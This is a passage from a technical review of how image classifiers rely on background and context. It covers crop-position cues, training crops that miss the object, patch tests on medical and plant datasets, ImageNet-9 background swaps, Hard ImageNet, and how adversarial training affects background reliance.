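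Van Hoorick and Vondrick, in *Dissecting Image Crops*, tested whether a network can use lens faults to tell which part of a photograph a patch came from. They divided about 700,000 Flickr photographs into 4 by 4 grids and trained a network to identify the cell that a 96 by 96 pixel patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, and did better on detailed patches with visible colour fringes than on smooth or blurry ones. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers imitated a common lens fault by slightly shrinking the green channel of the test pictures towards the centre. This is good evidence that the network used the fringes.

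They also trained a larger system to detect whether someone had cropped a photograph. It was right 86% of the time on Flickr pictures, while 16 people who judged 100 of them were right 67% of the time. A version that saw only a small thumbnail, in which lens faults are barely visible, was right 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 58% on a small set of deliberately tilted photographs. It had apparently learned photographers' habits, such as not cutting a face in half.

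A crop therefore carries some evidence of where it was cut. If a tester takes context crops from the left side of cow pictures and the right side of camel pictures, a new model trained on those crops could tell the classes apart partly by position. The risk is greatest with crops from high-resolution photographs. Adding colour fringes did not affect the thumbnail version, so shrinking a picture probably removes most of this evidence.

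### Training crops that miss the object

Training can also reward the use of context. In random-resized cropping, a standard part of training on ImageNet, the program cuts a new random rectangle from a picture each time it uses the picture, then resizes the rectangle to the model's input size. The rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the picture's area. The label stays the same, even if the rectangle contains only a barn and the label is "ox".

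Yun and colleagues drew 100 such crops from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Eight per cent of the crops did not overlap the object's bounding box. If the training pictures are similar, one pass through all 1.28 million of them would include about 100,000 crops labelled with an object they don't contain. The team trained its networks for 300 passes, which would include about 31 million of these mislabelled crops.

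They also report that only 23.5% of the crops had an "intersection over union" above 50% with the box. This measure is the area that the crop and box share, divided by the total area they cover together. It can be low even when the crop lies entirely inside the box. For example, if the box fills half the picture and a crop inside it covers a fifth of the picture, the value is only 0.2/0.5 = 40%. The 8% is therefore the better guide to how often the model has to answer from context alone during training.

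The usual training penalty shows what a model learns from these crops. For a group of crops that look alike to the model, the average penalty is

penalty = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the share of the group with label k, pₖ is the probability the model gives to that label, and the sum runs over all classes. The penalty is smallest when p equals q for every class. If 60% of the crops showing only grass have the label "cow", the model does best by giving "cow" a probability of 60%. On a grass crop labelled "cow", its penalty is then −log 0.6, or about 0.5. A model that ignored the grass and spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would have a penalty of 6.9.

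A model trained this way has been trained to name objects that are missing from the image, so its success on context-only crops is expected. That success shows that the model has learned the link between grass and cows, but not how much the grass affects its prediction when the image shows a camel on grass.

Yun and colleagues tried to correct the labels by giving each crop its own mixture of them. They based each mixture on scores that a stronger network, trained on additional data, produced for each region of each training picture. With the new labels, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9% on ImageNet, and from 25.9% to 34.6% on a test where objects appear on backgrounds chosen to mislead the model.

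The larger gain on misleading backgrounds is consistent with the idea that wrongly labelled crops encourage models to use context. But the new labels also named several objects per picture and contained information from a stronger network. The team measured the separate effects of local labels and multiple labels only on ordinary ImageNet accuracy, where each contributed about equally. It is still unclear how much of the gain on misleading backgrounds came from relabelling crops that missed the object.

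#### Random crops and texture

Random crops also affect what a model learns about the object itself. A crop of a cat's flank shows its fur but not its outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that this makes texture a more dependable cue than shape. They trained four networks on ImageNet with random crops and again with centre crops only. They then tested the networks on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture.

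| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Training on random crops made every network more accurate on ImageNet and more reliant on texture. Random crops are only part of the cause, since networks trained on centre crops also followed texture most of the time. Crop size also matters. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with colour distortion, blur and noise. When they raised the smallest permitted crop from 8% to 64% of the picture, shape bias rose from 36.1% to 48.7% and ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.9% to 73.5%.

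These experiments used four older convolutional networks and tested only the texture of objects, not their surroundings. The result may still apply to surroundings, because grass, water and foliage are textures that a model can recognise from almost any small piece.

Altering training pictures in more varied ways does not reliably reduce the use of context. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without such changes with one whose training included altered colours, erased regions and mixtures of two pictures. The second model scored higher on ordinary ImageNet pictures (80.3% against 76.1%), but lower when the object filled a quarter of the picture, in the corner of a random background (36.4% against 46.6%).

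## Testing models on small patches of background

In 2008, the computer scientist Lior Shamir tested face-recognition benchmarks by cropping each photograph to a small piece of background that included none of the face or hair. A program could still identify the person far more often than chance.

Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) describe later work with the method in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*. In 2015, Shamir and a co-author applied it to older object-recognition benchmarks and found above-chance accuracy in every one. In 2021, he and another co-author trained convolutional networks on patches of 20 by 20 pixels. On the face collection Yale Faces B, the networks identified the person from patches of the top left corner 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, they classified background patches with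 30.75% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The effect is stronger in pictures taken under controlled conditions. A network that Erukude and colleagues trained on corner patches from COIL-20, which shows twenty objects on a turntable, scored about 28%, where guessing gives 5%. On Imagenette, ten classes of web photographs from ImageNet, the same kind of network scored about 17%, where guessing gives 10%. A likely reason is that a laboratory photographs each object in one session, so slight differences in light or the camera sensor can identify the object. Web photographs of one class come from many cameras and places.

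### The procedure

Recent studies follow nearly the same steps:

1. Cut five squares of 20 by 20 pixels from each image, one from each corner and one from the centre.
2. Give each patch the label of its source image. A patch of bare soil from a photograph of a diseased cassava plant keeps the name of the disease.
3. Enlarge the patch to the network's input size, usually 224 by 224 pixels.
4. Run a classifier on the patches and compute its accuracy separately for each of the five positions.
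5. Compare the accuracy with chance, which these studies usually define as 1/K for K classes.

One patch covers 0.6% of a 256 by 256 pixel image. Enlarging it turns each original pixel into about 125 pixels, so the network receives a blurry area of colour, and the blur itself can distort the result.

Using fixed positions makes the test less work, because nobody has to outline the objects. But it also means nobody has checked whether a given patch is free of object evidence, and the centre patch often contains some.

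The classifier in step 4 can be a frozen model or a retrained one. If a network retrained on, say, the top left patches scores well, something in that corner predicts the label in this dataset. But a network trained on full images may never have used that signal, perhaps because the object was easier to learn from.

If a frozen network scores clearly above the majority baseline, that particular network has linked something in the corner to the class. A low score is harder to interpret for a frozen network than for a retrained one. If a retrained network scores low, the patches probably contain little that such a network can learn. A frozen network may score low either because it didn't learn to use the corners during training or because the enlarged patch is blurry and unlike any of its training images.

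### Retrained networks on cancer images

Shamir's group ran the largest retrained test, reported in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). They used thirteen cancer image datasets, four of which are the same collection of breast tissue at four magnifications, and reduced each dataset to two classes, cancer present and cancer absent. They then trained four common networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16) on the full images, and trained them again on the patches from each of the five positions.

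The table lists their main results. For ISIC-2016, a further set of skin images, VGG16 scored 80.21% on the patches from every position.

| Dataset | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on patches |
|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | up to 88.46% | up to 75.64% |
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 94.36% to 95.01% | 93.42% at every corner |
| NoduleMNIST (chest CT), VGG16 | 84.84% | 85.81% at the centre |
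| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | up to 98.72% | 81.98% to 90.07% |
| BreakHis (breast tissue, four magnifications) | up to 95% | up to 88% |
| ISIC-2017 (skin), VGG16 | 79.83% | 80.5% at every position |
| ISIC-2018 (skin) | up to 88.29% | up to 76.57% |
| ISIC-2019 (skin) | 67.93% to 70.93% | 54.33% to 63.75% |
| IDC (breast tissue) | above 89% | about 85% or more |

Okonoda and colleagues compare these scores with 50% and conclude that the networks can detect cancer from patches without medical content. But 50% is the right baseline only if half the images show cancer.

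The highest corner score, 93.42% on DermaMNIST, is probably not evidence of a cue. The team trained four networks on each of four corners, and all sixteen resulting models had the same accuracy to two decimal places. Models that had learned something from the patches would make different mistakes. The simplest explanation is that all of them answered "no cancer" for every patch and that 93.42% of the test images show no cancer. This fits a follow-up experiment in which the team balanced the classes by using only 458 images per class from a dataset of 10,015, presumably because one class was rare.

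VGG16's identical scores across positions on ISIC-2016 and ISIC-2017 suggest the same thing. If 80.5% is the majority baseline for ISIC-2017, then VGG16's 79.83% on full images was slightly worse than it would have scored by never diagnosing cancer. The dataset's problem would then be that accuracy is a poor measure on it, rather than that the background reveals the diagnosis.

#### The balanced experiments

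The team repeated some experiments with classes of equal size and reports that accuracy on patches stayed well above chance. For PathMNIST, however, the published figures show that the test images were not balanced. InceptionV3's column headings appear to be out of order, but its numbers are consistent only if, on three of the four corners, the network gave every patch the same answer and was right 81.36% of the time. On a balanced test set, a single answer would be right 50% of the time. The other networks scored at most about 1.5 points above 81.36% on patches. The classes may have been balanced only for training. If so, the balanced DermaMNIST run, where patch scores were often above 90%, has the same weakness.

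The balanced ISIC-2018 results are similar. Accuracy on patches was around 63%, which Okonoda and colleagues describe as higher than chance. But recall, the share of cancers that a network detects, was at most 8.2%, so the networks had learned little from the patches. The paper prints the same figures under BreastMNIST, with some row labels changed, so one of the two tables must be wrong. On the balanced ISIC-2019 images, Okonoda and colleagues describe the patch results as about chance.

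Some results exceed the majority baseline. In BreakHis, 68% to 69% of the images show cancer, and the paper reports patch scores of up to 88%. Its summary table for the lowest magnification lists only 55% to 73%. On PathMNIST, InceptionV3 reached 90.07% with centre patches in the first experiment. That is almost 9 points above the 81.36% baseline, if the test images were the same.

#### Tissue in every patch

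BreakHis and PathMNIST are collections of tissue slides in which the subject usually fills the frame. Okonoda and colleagues argue that a patch of 20 by 20 pixels is too small to show tissue structure and so can't support a reliable diagnosis. That is probably true for a pathologist looking at one patch, but a network needs only a weak statistical link between patch and label to beat the baseline over thousands of patches.

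Colour could help a model classify an image from a small patch. The usual stain turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink, so a patch's colour partly reflects how densely the nuclei are packed, and many tumours are dense with nuclei. In PathMNIST, colour is even more clearly linked to the label, because the class "cancer absent" includes images of fat and of empty background. A pale patch from such an image is good evidence that the image shows no cancer. Because the task is to classify the tissue, the patch counts as object evidence under the definition used for crop tests.

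Erukude and colleagues, in an earlier paper that Shamir co-wrote, say that testing on blank background is impossible when the entire image is meaningful for the task, because the relevant content could explain a good score. For such cases, they propose comparing accuracy before and after filtering the whole image. When they applied a median filter followed by a wavelet transform, accuracy fell on two sets of web photographs but held steady or rose on sets taken under controlled conditions.

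Centre patches have the same weakness in other kinds of image. The CT images in NoduleMNIST are centred on the nodule, and the authors acknowledge that a centre patch may contain part of it, so VGG16's score of 85.81% on these patches is not evidence of a shortcut. Corners of skin photographs are a fairer test because they mostly show plain skin or a black border, but the scores on them look like the result of predicting the most common class.

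#### Patients in both halves of the split

A real signal from a blank patch could come from having images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. BreakHis has 7,909 images from 82 patients, about 96 per patient, and IDC has 277,524 images from 162 slides, about 1,700 per slide. Okonoda and colleagues describe a standard split into 80% training images and 10% each for validation and testing, but do not mention keeping each patient's images in the same set.

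If the split was random, practically every patient in the test set also appears in the training set. Each slide has its own shade of stain, so a network could recognise the slide from a corner patch and repeat the diagnosis it learned for that slide. This shortcut would also inflate the score on full images, but it doesn't require cancer patients' slides to look different from other people's. A split by patient would distinguish the two explanations, because recognising slides would no longer help the network, but a difference in staining between cancer and non-cancer slides still would.

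The paper's strongest claim, that its networks did not learn only from cancer-specific features, also goes beyond what a retrained test can establish. The networks that classified patches had never seen a full image, so we cannot tell from their success what the networks trained on full images had learned.

### Frozen networks on farm and plant images

The same group addressed this in September 2026 by taking networks trained on full images and running them on patches without further training. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues, 2026) used eight datasets of crops, weeds, plant diseases and flowers. The researchers fine-tuned four networks from the same families as in the cancer study on 70% of each dataset, used 10% to decide when to stop, and tested on the remaining 20%. They rotated and mirrored the training images and changed their brightness,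 but did not crop them. The networks were therefore not trained on fragments of these photographs, although they started from weights learned on ImageNet.

For each dataset, the team averaged the patch accuracy over four networks and five positions, which gives twenty scores, and subtracted chance:

Δ = 100 × (Ā − 1/K)

Here Ā is the average patch accuracy, K is the number of classes and Δ is the margin in percentage points. They call a margin of 10 points or more high contextual bias, 3 to 10 points moderate, and less than 3 low. They chose these limits to summarise their own results and don't propose them as general standards. They used a difference rather than a ratio because, when chance accuracy is 1%, a model with 2% accuracy doubles it but gets only one more answer right per hundred.

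| Dataset | Classes | Chance (1/K) | Full images | Patches, mean | Patches, range | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | 85.6–92.4% | 41.1 |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | 51.3–55.0% | 40.6 |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | 58.4–80.6% | 20.2 |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | 16.0–55.8% | 13.6 |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | 11.4–22.8% | 7.8 |
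| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | 9.1–19.1% | 6.2 |
| Oxford-102 | 102 | 0.98% | 86.2% | 1.7% | 0.6–3.9% | 0.7 |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | 2.0–7.1% | 0.03 |

The networks for WeedCrop lose only about one point when almost the whole image is gone. Whether this means they hardly need the plants depends on how many of the images belong to the larger class. The networks for PlantDoc, which shows diseased leaves in the field, fall to chance. They may not use the background, or they may just be unable to use it in an enlarged fragment.

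#### DeepWeeds and its largest class

Dalal and colleagues saw that unequal class sizes could produce high margins, and they reanalysed the four datasets with the highest margins. They first computed macro recall, which is the share of each class's images that the network recognises, averaged over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. A network that always gives the same answer recognises 100% of one class and 0% of the others, so with nine classes its macro recall is 11.1%, however common that class is.

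On DeepWeeds patches, macro recall was close to 11.2%, the value for random guessing, although accuracy was about 52%. These two numbers are enough to estimate the size of the largest class. Accuracy is the average of the nine recalls r, weighted by each class's share w of the images, so it cannot exceed the largest share multiplied by the sum of the recalls:

accuracy = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉ ≤ w_max × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₉)

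The recalls sum to about 9 × 11.2%, or 1.01, so the largest class must hold at least 51.7%/1.01 of the images, which is about 51%. Always guessing that class would score about as well as the networks did on patches. Against this majority baseline, DeepWeeds' margin is close to zero instead of 40.6 points.

The team then balanced the test set by randomly discarding images until every class had as many images as the smallest one. DeepWeeds patch accuracy fell to about chance level for nine classes at all five positions. The original score had come from predicting the most common class, so it is not evidence that these networks use the background.

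#### WeedCrop, Cassava and OpenSprayer

The class sizes of the two-class datasets can also be estimated, from the random-guessing scores in the paper. These include macro F1, which combines precision (the share of a network's answers for a class that are right) with recall, and then averages over the classes. If the larger class has a share p of the images, random guessing gives

macro F1 = ½ × [p/(p + ½) + (1 − p)/(3/2 − p)]

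Dalal and colleagues report 38.7% for WeedCrop and 44.8% for OpenSprayer. Solving for p puts the largest class at about 93% for WeedCrop and 81% for OpenSprayer.

For WeedCrop, always naming the larger class would score about as well as the networks did on full images (92.2%) and on patches (91.1%), so the small drop between the two scores is almost no evidence about the background's role. Balancing the classes confirmed this for InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, which fell almost exactly to the scores of a constant answer, 50% accuracy and a macro F1 of 33%. The other two networks, DenseNet121 and VGG16, stayed above chance, with a macro F1 of 45% to 54% at most positions. However, the balanced set was small. WeedCrop's test set has about 560 images, of which about 40 would belong to the rarer class, so an accuracy measured on 80 balanced images has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points.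 The team drew only one balanced sample per dataset and names this as a limitation.

The cassava results also depend on the network. After balancing, ResNet50V2 kept the clearest signal and InceptionV3 was slightly above chance, while DenseNet121 and VGG16 were near or below chance on most measures.

OpenSprayer, a set of weed images taken from a spraying platform, is the most convincing case. All four networks stayed above 50% on the balanced patches, and balancing lowered their results only modestly. With about 390 images per class, chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenSprayer's original patch accuracy was 70.2%, below the 81% that always guessing the larger class would give. The networks assigned many patches to the rarer class, which lowered their accuracy on the unbalanced test set, but they did so more often for patches that belonged to that class. Comparing raw accuracy with 1/K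 overstated the evidence for DeepWeeds and WeedCrop, and comparing it only with the majority baseline would have missed the evidence for OpenSprayer.

No one yet knows what the OpenSprayer networks picked up from the patches. Weeds photographed from above can appear anywhere in the frame, including the corners, so some patches contain part of a plant, which is why Dalal and colleagues call them "background-dominated". To rule out the visible weeds as an explanation, someone would have to remove those patches and run the test again. Dalal and colleagues also point out that their test can't distinguish a dependable regularity, such as the soil a weed prefers, from an accident of how the images were collected.

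### PlantVillage in both versions

PlantVillage is the only dataset in this group with both a retrained test and a frozen test. Each of its 54,305 images shows a single leaf, healthy or diseased, on a grey or black surface. Noyan (2022) reduced each image to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*. He trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of these eight-pixel images and tested it on the rest. It chose the correct class out of 38 for 49.0% of the test images, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

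As a control, Noyan ran the same test on handwritten digits, whose margins should reveal nothing. The random forest scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. He gives no class sizes for PlantVillage, but a model that always gave the same answer would score 49% there only if one of the 38 classes held almost half the images.

Noyan attributes the cue to the conditions of photography. It can't be natural scenery, because all the leaves lie on similar surfaces. The pictures were taken outdoors with a single camera, on sunny and cloudy days. If most of the leaves with a given disease were photographed in one session, the brightness of the surface would help to identify the disease.

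He also tested whether cutting out the leaf removes such traces. He measured the blur of each image and trained a random forest on that one number. It scored 11.7% on whole images, 10.8% on backgrounds and 10.0% on leaves alone. He concludes that removing the background does not remove the bias. This result is much weaker than the one with eight pixels, because a model could get similar scores by always guessing the same class if that class held a tenth of the images.

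The frozen networks of Dalal and colleagues averaged only 12.9% on PlantVillage patches, against 6.7% for guessing. It is tempting to conclude that the dataset contains a strong cue which networks trained on full images mostly ignore. That may be so, since the leaf itself is very informative. Noyan cites an earlier network that lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when its developers removed the backgrounds. But the two tests differ in too many ways to settle it:

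- Noyan's version has 38 classes and the frozen test has 15, even though both papers give a total of about 54,000 images.
- Eight pixels from around the border show how the light changes across the picture. A single corner patch does not.
- The random forest trained on exactly the kind of input it was tested on, while the frozen networks had to interpret enlarged fragments.

Together, the two results show that PlantVillage images have a usable cue at their borders and that four ordinary networks could make little use of one small patch of border. They don't show how much the same networks use the border when given the whole image. To find out, a researcher would need to run both versions of the test with the same classes, regions and type of network, then change the border of full images while leaving the leaf alone.

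*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) proposes testing PlantVillage classifiers on original, leaf-only and background-only images. It describes itself as the first to quantify background bias in plant disease recognition, although Noyan published his figures four years earlier.

### Looking inside the networks

Accuracy on patches doesn't reveal which visual property a network responds to. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi looked for such properties in five of the eight agricultural datasets. They recorded how strongly individual neurons, the units inside a network, responded to each patch, and measured the patch's edges, textures and other properties with standard formulas. A program then searched for a description, such as a range of edge strength,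 that separated the patches a neuron responded to strongly from those it responded to weakly.

The team checked each description on patches the program had not used. It counted a link between a neuron and a property as validated if the neuron responded more strongly to the matching patches and the difference was statistically significant and at least medium-sized. Of the 48,013 links tested, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. Edges and two kinds of texture measure had the highest pass rates.

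One might expect more validated links where networks did better on patches. The results show no such pattern:

| Dataset | Patch margin over 1/K (points) | Validated links |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 | 0.7 | 28.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, but with only five datasets, even a fairly strong relationship could go unnoticed. The first column is a doubtful measure of reliance on context, because the earlier reanalysis traced much of WeedCrop's margin to unequal classes. A neuron can also respond to soil texture without affecting the network's classification, and the team says that its links do not establish which properties cause a classification. It proposes changing or removing those properties in the images and checking whether the classifications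 change.

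## Removing the object or changing its background

A patch cut from a fixed position may contain part of the object, and enlarging the patch makes it blurry. A tester who knows where the object is can avoid both problems by removing the object and leaving the rest of the picture at its original size. The tester can mark the object with a bounding box, which is quick to draw, or with a segmentation mask, which marks every pixel of the object. With a mask, the tester can also paste the object onto another background to make conflict images, which cropping alone cannot produce.

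### How ImageNet-9 is built

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used both methods to build ImageNet-9. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. Because the classes are the same size, the majority baseline and random guessing are both 11.1%.

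The team used ImageNet's existing bounding boxes and a program called GrabCut, which estimates an object's outline. From each picture they made these versions:

| Version | Where the object was | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Background only, black | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Background only, tiled | Rectangle filled with copies of a strip of the background | Unchanged |
| Object removed | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
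| Object only | Object | Black |
| Same-class background | Object | From a picture of the same class |
| Random background | Object | From a picture of a randomly chosen class |
| Next-class background | Object | From a picture of the next class on the list |

They filled the rectangles with copied strips because an inpainting program might have put the object back. For example, it could learn to complete a damaged flower by adding an insect. They also checked the test pictures by hand and removed those where a second animal of the same class was still visible outside the box.

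### Accuracy on backgrounds alone

The team first trained networks only on pictures without the object. These networks correctly classified about 40 to 50% of new pictures of the same kind, and about as many of the original, unedited pictures. ImageNet backgrounds therefore contain enough information to classify almost half the pictures.

Part of this cue is the size of the rectangle left where the object was removed, which indicates how large the object was. A network trained on objects against black, which had never seen a background, scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, and Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the rectangles.

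In the frozen-model tests, accuracy on tiled backgrounds depended on the training data. Networks trained on whole pictures of the nine classes scored 42 to 46%, while those trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes scored 12 to 21%. Chance may be lower than 11% for the ImageNet networks, because only 370 of the 1,000 classes belong to the nine groups. If answers outside those groups count as errors, random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

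Like accuracy on context-only crops, background-only accuracy doesn't show how much a network uses the background when the object is visible. The network may score well by using a link between background and label that it ignores on normal pictures, or score poorly because pictures without an object look unfamiliar to it.

### The background gap

To measure how much the background matters when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues compare two sets of pasted pictures:

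background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds

Both sets contain the same objects, cut out by the same program, with the same rough edges and traces of the old background. These faults lower both accuracies by similar amounts, so the difference between the accuracies mostly reflects whether the new background suits the class.

| Network | Original pictures | Tiled background only | Same-class background | Random background | Gap (points) |
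|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0, trained on ImageNet | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The network in the last row scores 20.7 points lower on the random backgrounds than on the original pictures. It loses 6.4 of those points even when the new background suits the class, so the cutting and pasting probably caused that part of the drop. Without the same-class set, a tester might attribute the whole drop to the background.

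The gap and background-only accuracy can rank networks differently. EfficientNet-b0 has twice the gap of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, even though it does worse on backgrounds alone. Among the five networks trained on the nine classes, the weakest had the lowest background-only accuracy (41.5%) and the largest gap (22 points), while the strongest scored 45.7% and had a gap of 13 points. Better networks extracted more information from the background but depended on it less when the object was visible. Xiao's team found the same trend among networks trained on ImageNet.

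The two ResNet-50s have nearly the same accuracy on the original pictures, but one has more than twice the gap of the other. The team did not find the reason. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more training pictures of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 points on next-class backgrounds, where the background always matches a wrong class. It also lowered accuracy somewhat on the original pictures.

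All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures should not be applied to current models. However, random backgrounds also lowered the accuracy of the newer ConvNeXt-Base in 2025 experiments by Fatima and colleagues.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated the share of pictures that a network can classify only with the help of the background. The network classified about 35% of pictures correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. This estimate is probably too high because, without a same-class control, it includes errors caused by the pasting.

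### Choosing the worst background

A random background gives the average effect. The team also searched for the most damaging background for each object, and reports that these adversarial backgrounds cause errors in up to 87.5% of pictures whose objects the network classifies correctly. An error counted only if the network answered with the background's class.

The figure still needs care, because the search had many chances to succeed. With 450 test pictures per class, each object could be paired with as many as 3,600 backgrounds from the other eight classes, and one success is sufficient. If every background had the same small probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the share of vulnerable objects would be

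1 − (1 − p)³⁶⁰⁰

This reaches 87.5% when p is only 0.06%. A network that resisted 99.9% of misleading backgrounds could therefore still appear to have almost no resistance in this test.

The successes were not independent, however, and the results for single backgrounds are more worrying. The most effective insect background caused a ResNet-50 to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. A search over thousands of backgrounds cannot explain that result, because a single background caused errors on many objects. Most insect backgrounds were much less effective. Together, the insect backgrounds caused this error on about 67% of the objects.

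### Small objects away from the centre

Fatima and colleagues resized objects and found that changing the background does the most harm when the object is small. In some classes, the object is small in ordinary photographs too. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collects 15 such classes, including ski, hockey puck, snorkel, sunglasses and the space bar of a keyboard.

The 15 classes came from an earlier project that examined, for each ImageNet class, the five units in a network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. In these classes, all five units responded to something other than the object. Moayeri's team hired people to outline the objects in 19,097 training pictures and 750 test pictures.

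Hard ImageNet uses RIVAL10 for comparison, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects from ten familiar classes such as car, dog and ship. The Hard ImageNet objects fill much less of the picture and are less often in the centre. The usual centre crop never removes more than a quarter of a RIVAL10 object, but it sometimes removes a Hard ImageNet object completely. A few of the "full" test pictures are therefore already context-only crops, and a network's ordinary score rises when it classifies them correctly.

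The team hid the objects in three ways and tested two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called DeiT. They had trained a new final layer for each network to choose among the 15 classes.

| Network | Nothing hidden | Object grey, outline visible | Whole box grey | Box filled with nearby background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| DeiT | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |

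Random guessing would give 6.7%. A grey silhouette still shows the object's shape, which a model can use, and covering the whole box lowers accuracy by another 4 to 7 points. Even then, DeiT is right on four pictures out of five. Without the new layer, DeiT had to choose among 1,000 classes, and it still named the missing object in more than half of the pictures, several times its rate on RIVAL10 pictures.

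These scores don't show that the networks ignore visible skis or snorkels. A person shown a skier on a snowy slope, with grey rectangles over the skis, would also choose "ski" from a list of 15. The test has no swapped backgrounds, so it can't measure a background gap.

Unedited photographs give some evidence about whether models rely on visible objects. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly the misleading cues were present. A standard ResNet-50 was clearly less accurate on the pictures with the weakest cues, such as skis without snow or a skier. Masking cannot explain this drop because the pictures were unedited, but pictures of skis without snow may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual viewpoint.

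### Adding noise instead of hiding the object

Another way to keep the object visible is to disturb it slightly. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), who introduced RIVAL10 in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to the object in one copy of a picture and to the background in another. If a network depends mostly on the object, noise on the object should do more harm. They call their measure relative foreground sensitivity:

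RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_obj is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. For example, accuracies of 80% and 60% average 70%. The largest possible difference is then 60 points (100% and 40%), so the RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. Dividing by this maximum allows comparison between a network that noise barely affects and one that it affects badly.

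On RIVAL10, the networks were on average more sensitive to noise on the object. The exceptions were ships and birds, where noise in the background did more harm in many pictures. On Hard ImageNet, RFS was negative for both networks in the table. At two noise levels, it was −0.18 and −0.27 for ResNet-50, and −0.19 and −0.35 for DeiT.

Object size accounts for some of this. Each pixel received equally strong noise, so a small object received much less noise in total than the large background around it. When both regions received the same total noise, the networks with the new final layers had similar RFS on both datasets at low noise levels. In the other comparisons, RFS stayed lower on Hard ImageNet.

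### Adversarial training and background reliance

In the RIVAL10 experiments, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the network types tested. Adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly despite adversarial perturbations of its training images. The result was surprising because many researchers had blamed networks' vulnerability to such attacks on their use of misleading cues, so they would have expected the training to reduce background reliance.

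In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi followed this up with twenty adversarially trained ResNets. Ten were trained on attacks that limited the total change to a picture, and the other ten on attacks that limited the change to each pixel.

On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten networks with the total limit and five of the ten with the per-pixel limit had a larger background gap than ordinarily trained networks. One of these networks, a ResNet-50, lost 18.9% of its accuracy when same-class backgrounds were replaced with random ones, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, all ten networks with the total limit and six of the ten with the per-pixel limit lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background was wrong for the bird.

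The paper explains the difference with a linear model, and a smaller example shows the idea. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of an object cue and a background cue that always agree in training. A weight of 2 on the object alone gives the same score as a weight of 1 on each cue. Now let an attacker change the cues by a total amount ε. The largest change in the score is

ε × √(w₁² + w₂²)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. This is 2ε for the model that uses only the object and about 1.4ε for the model that uses both. Using the background forces the attacker to divide a limited budget, so adversarial training rewards it.

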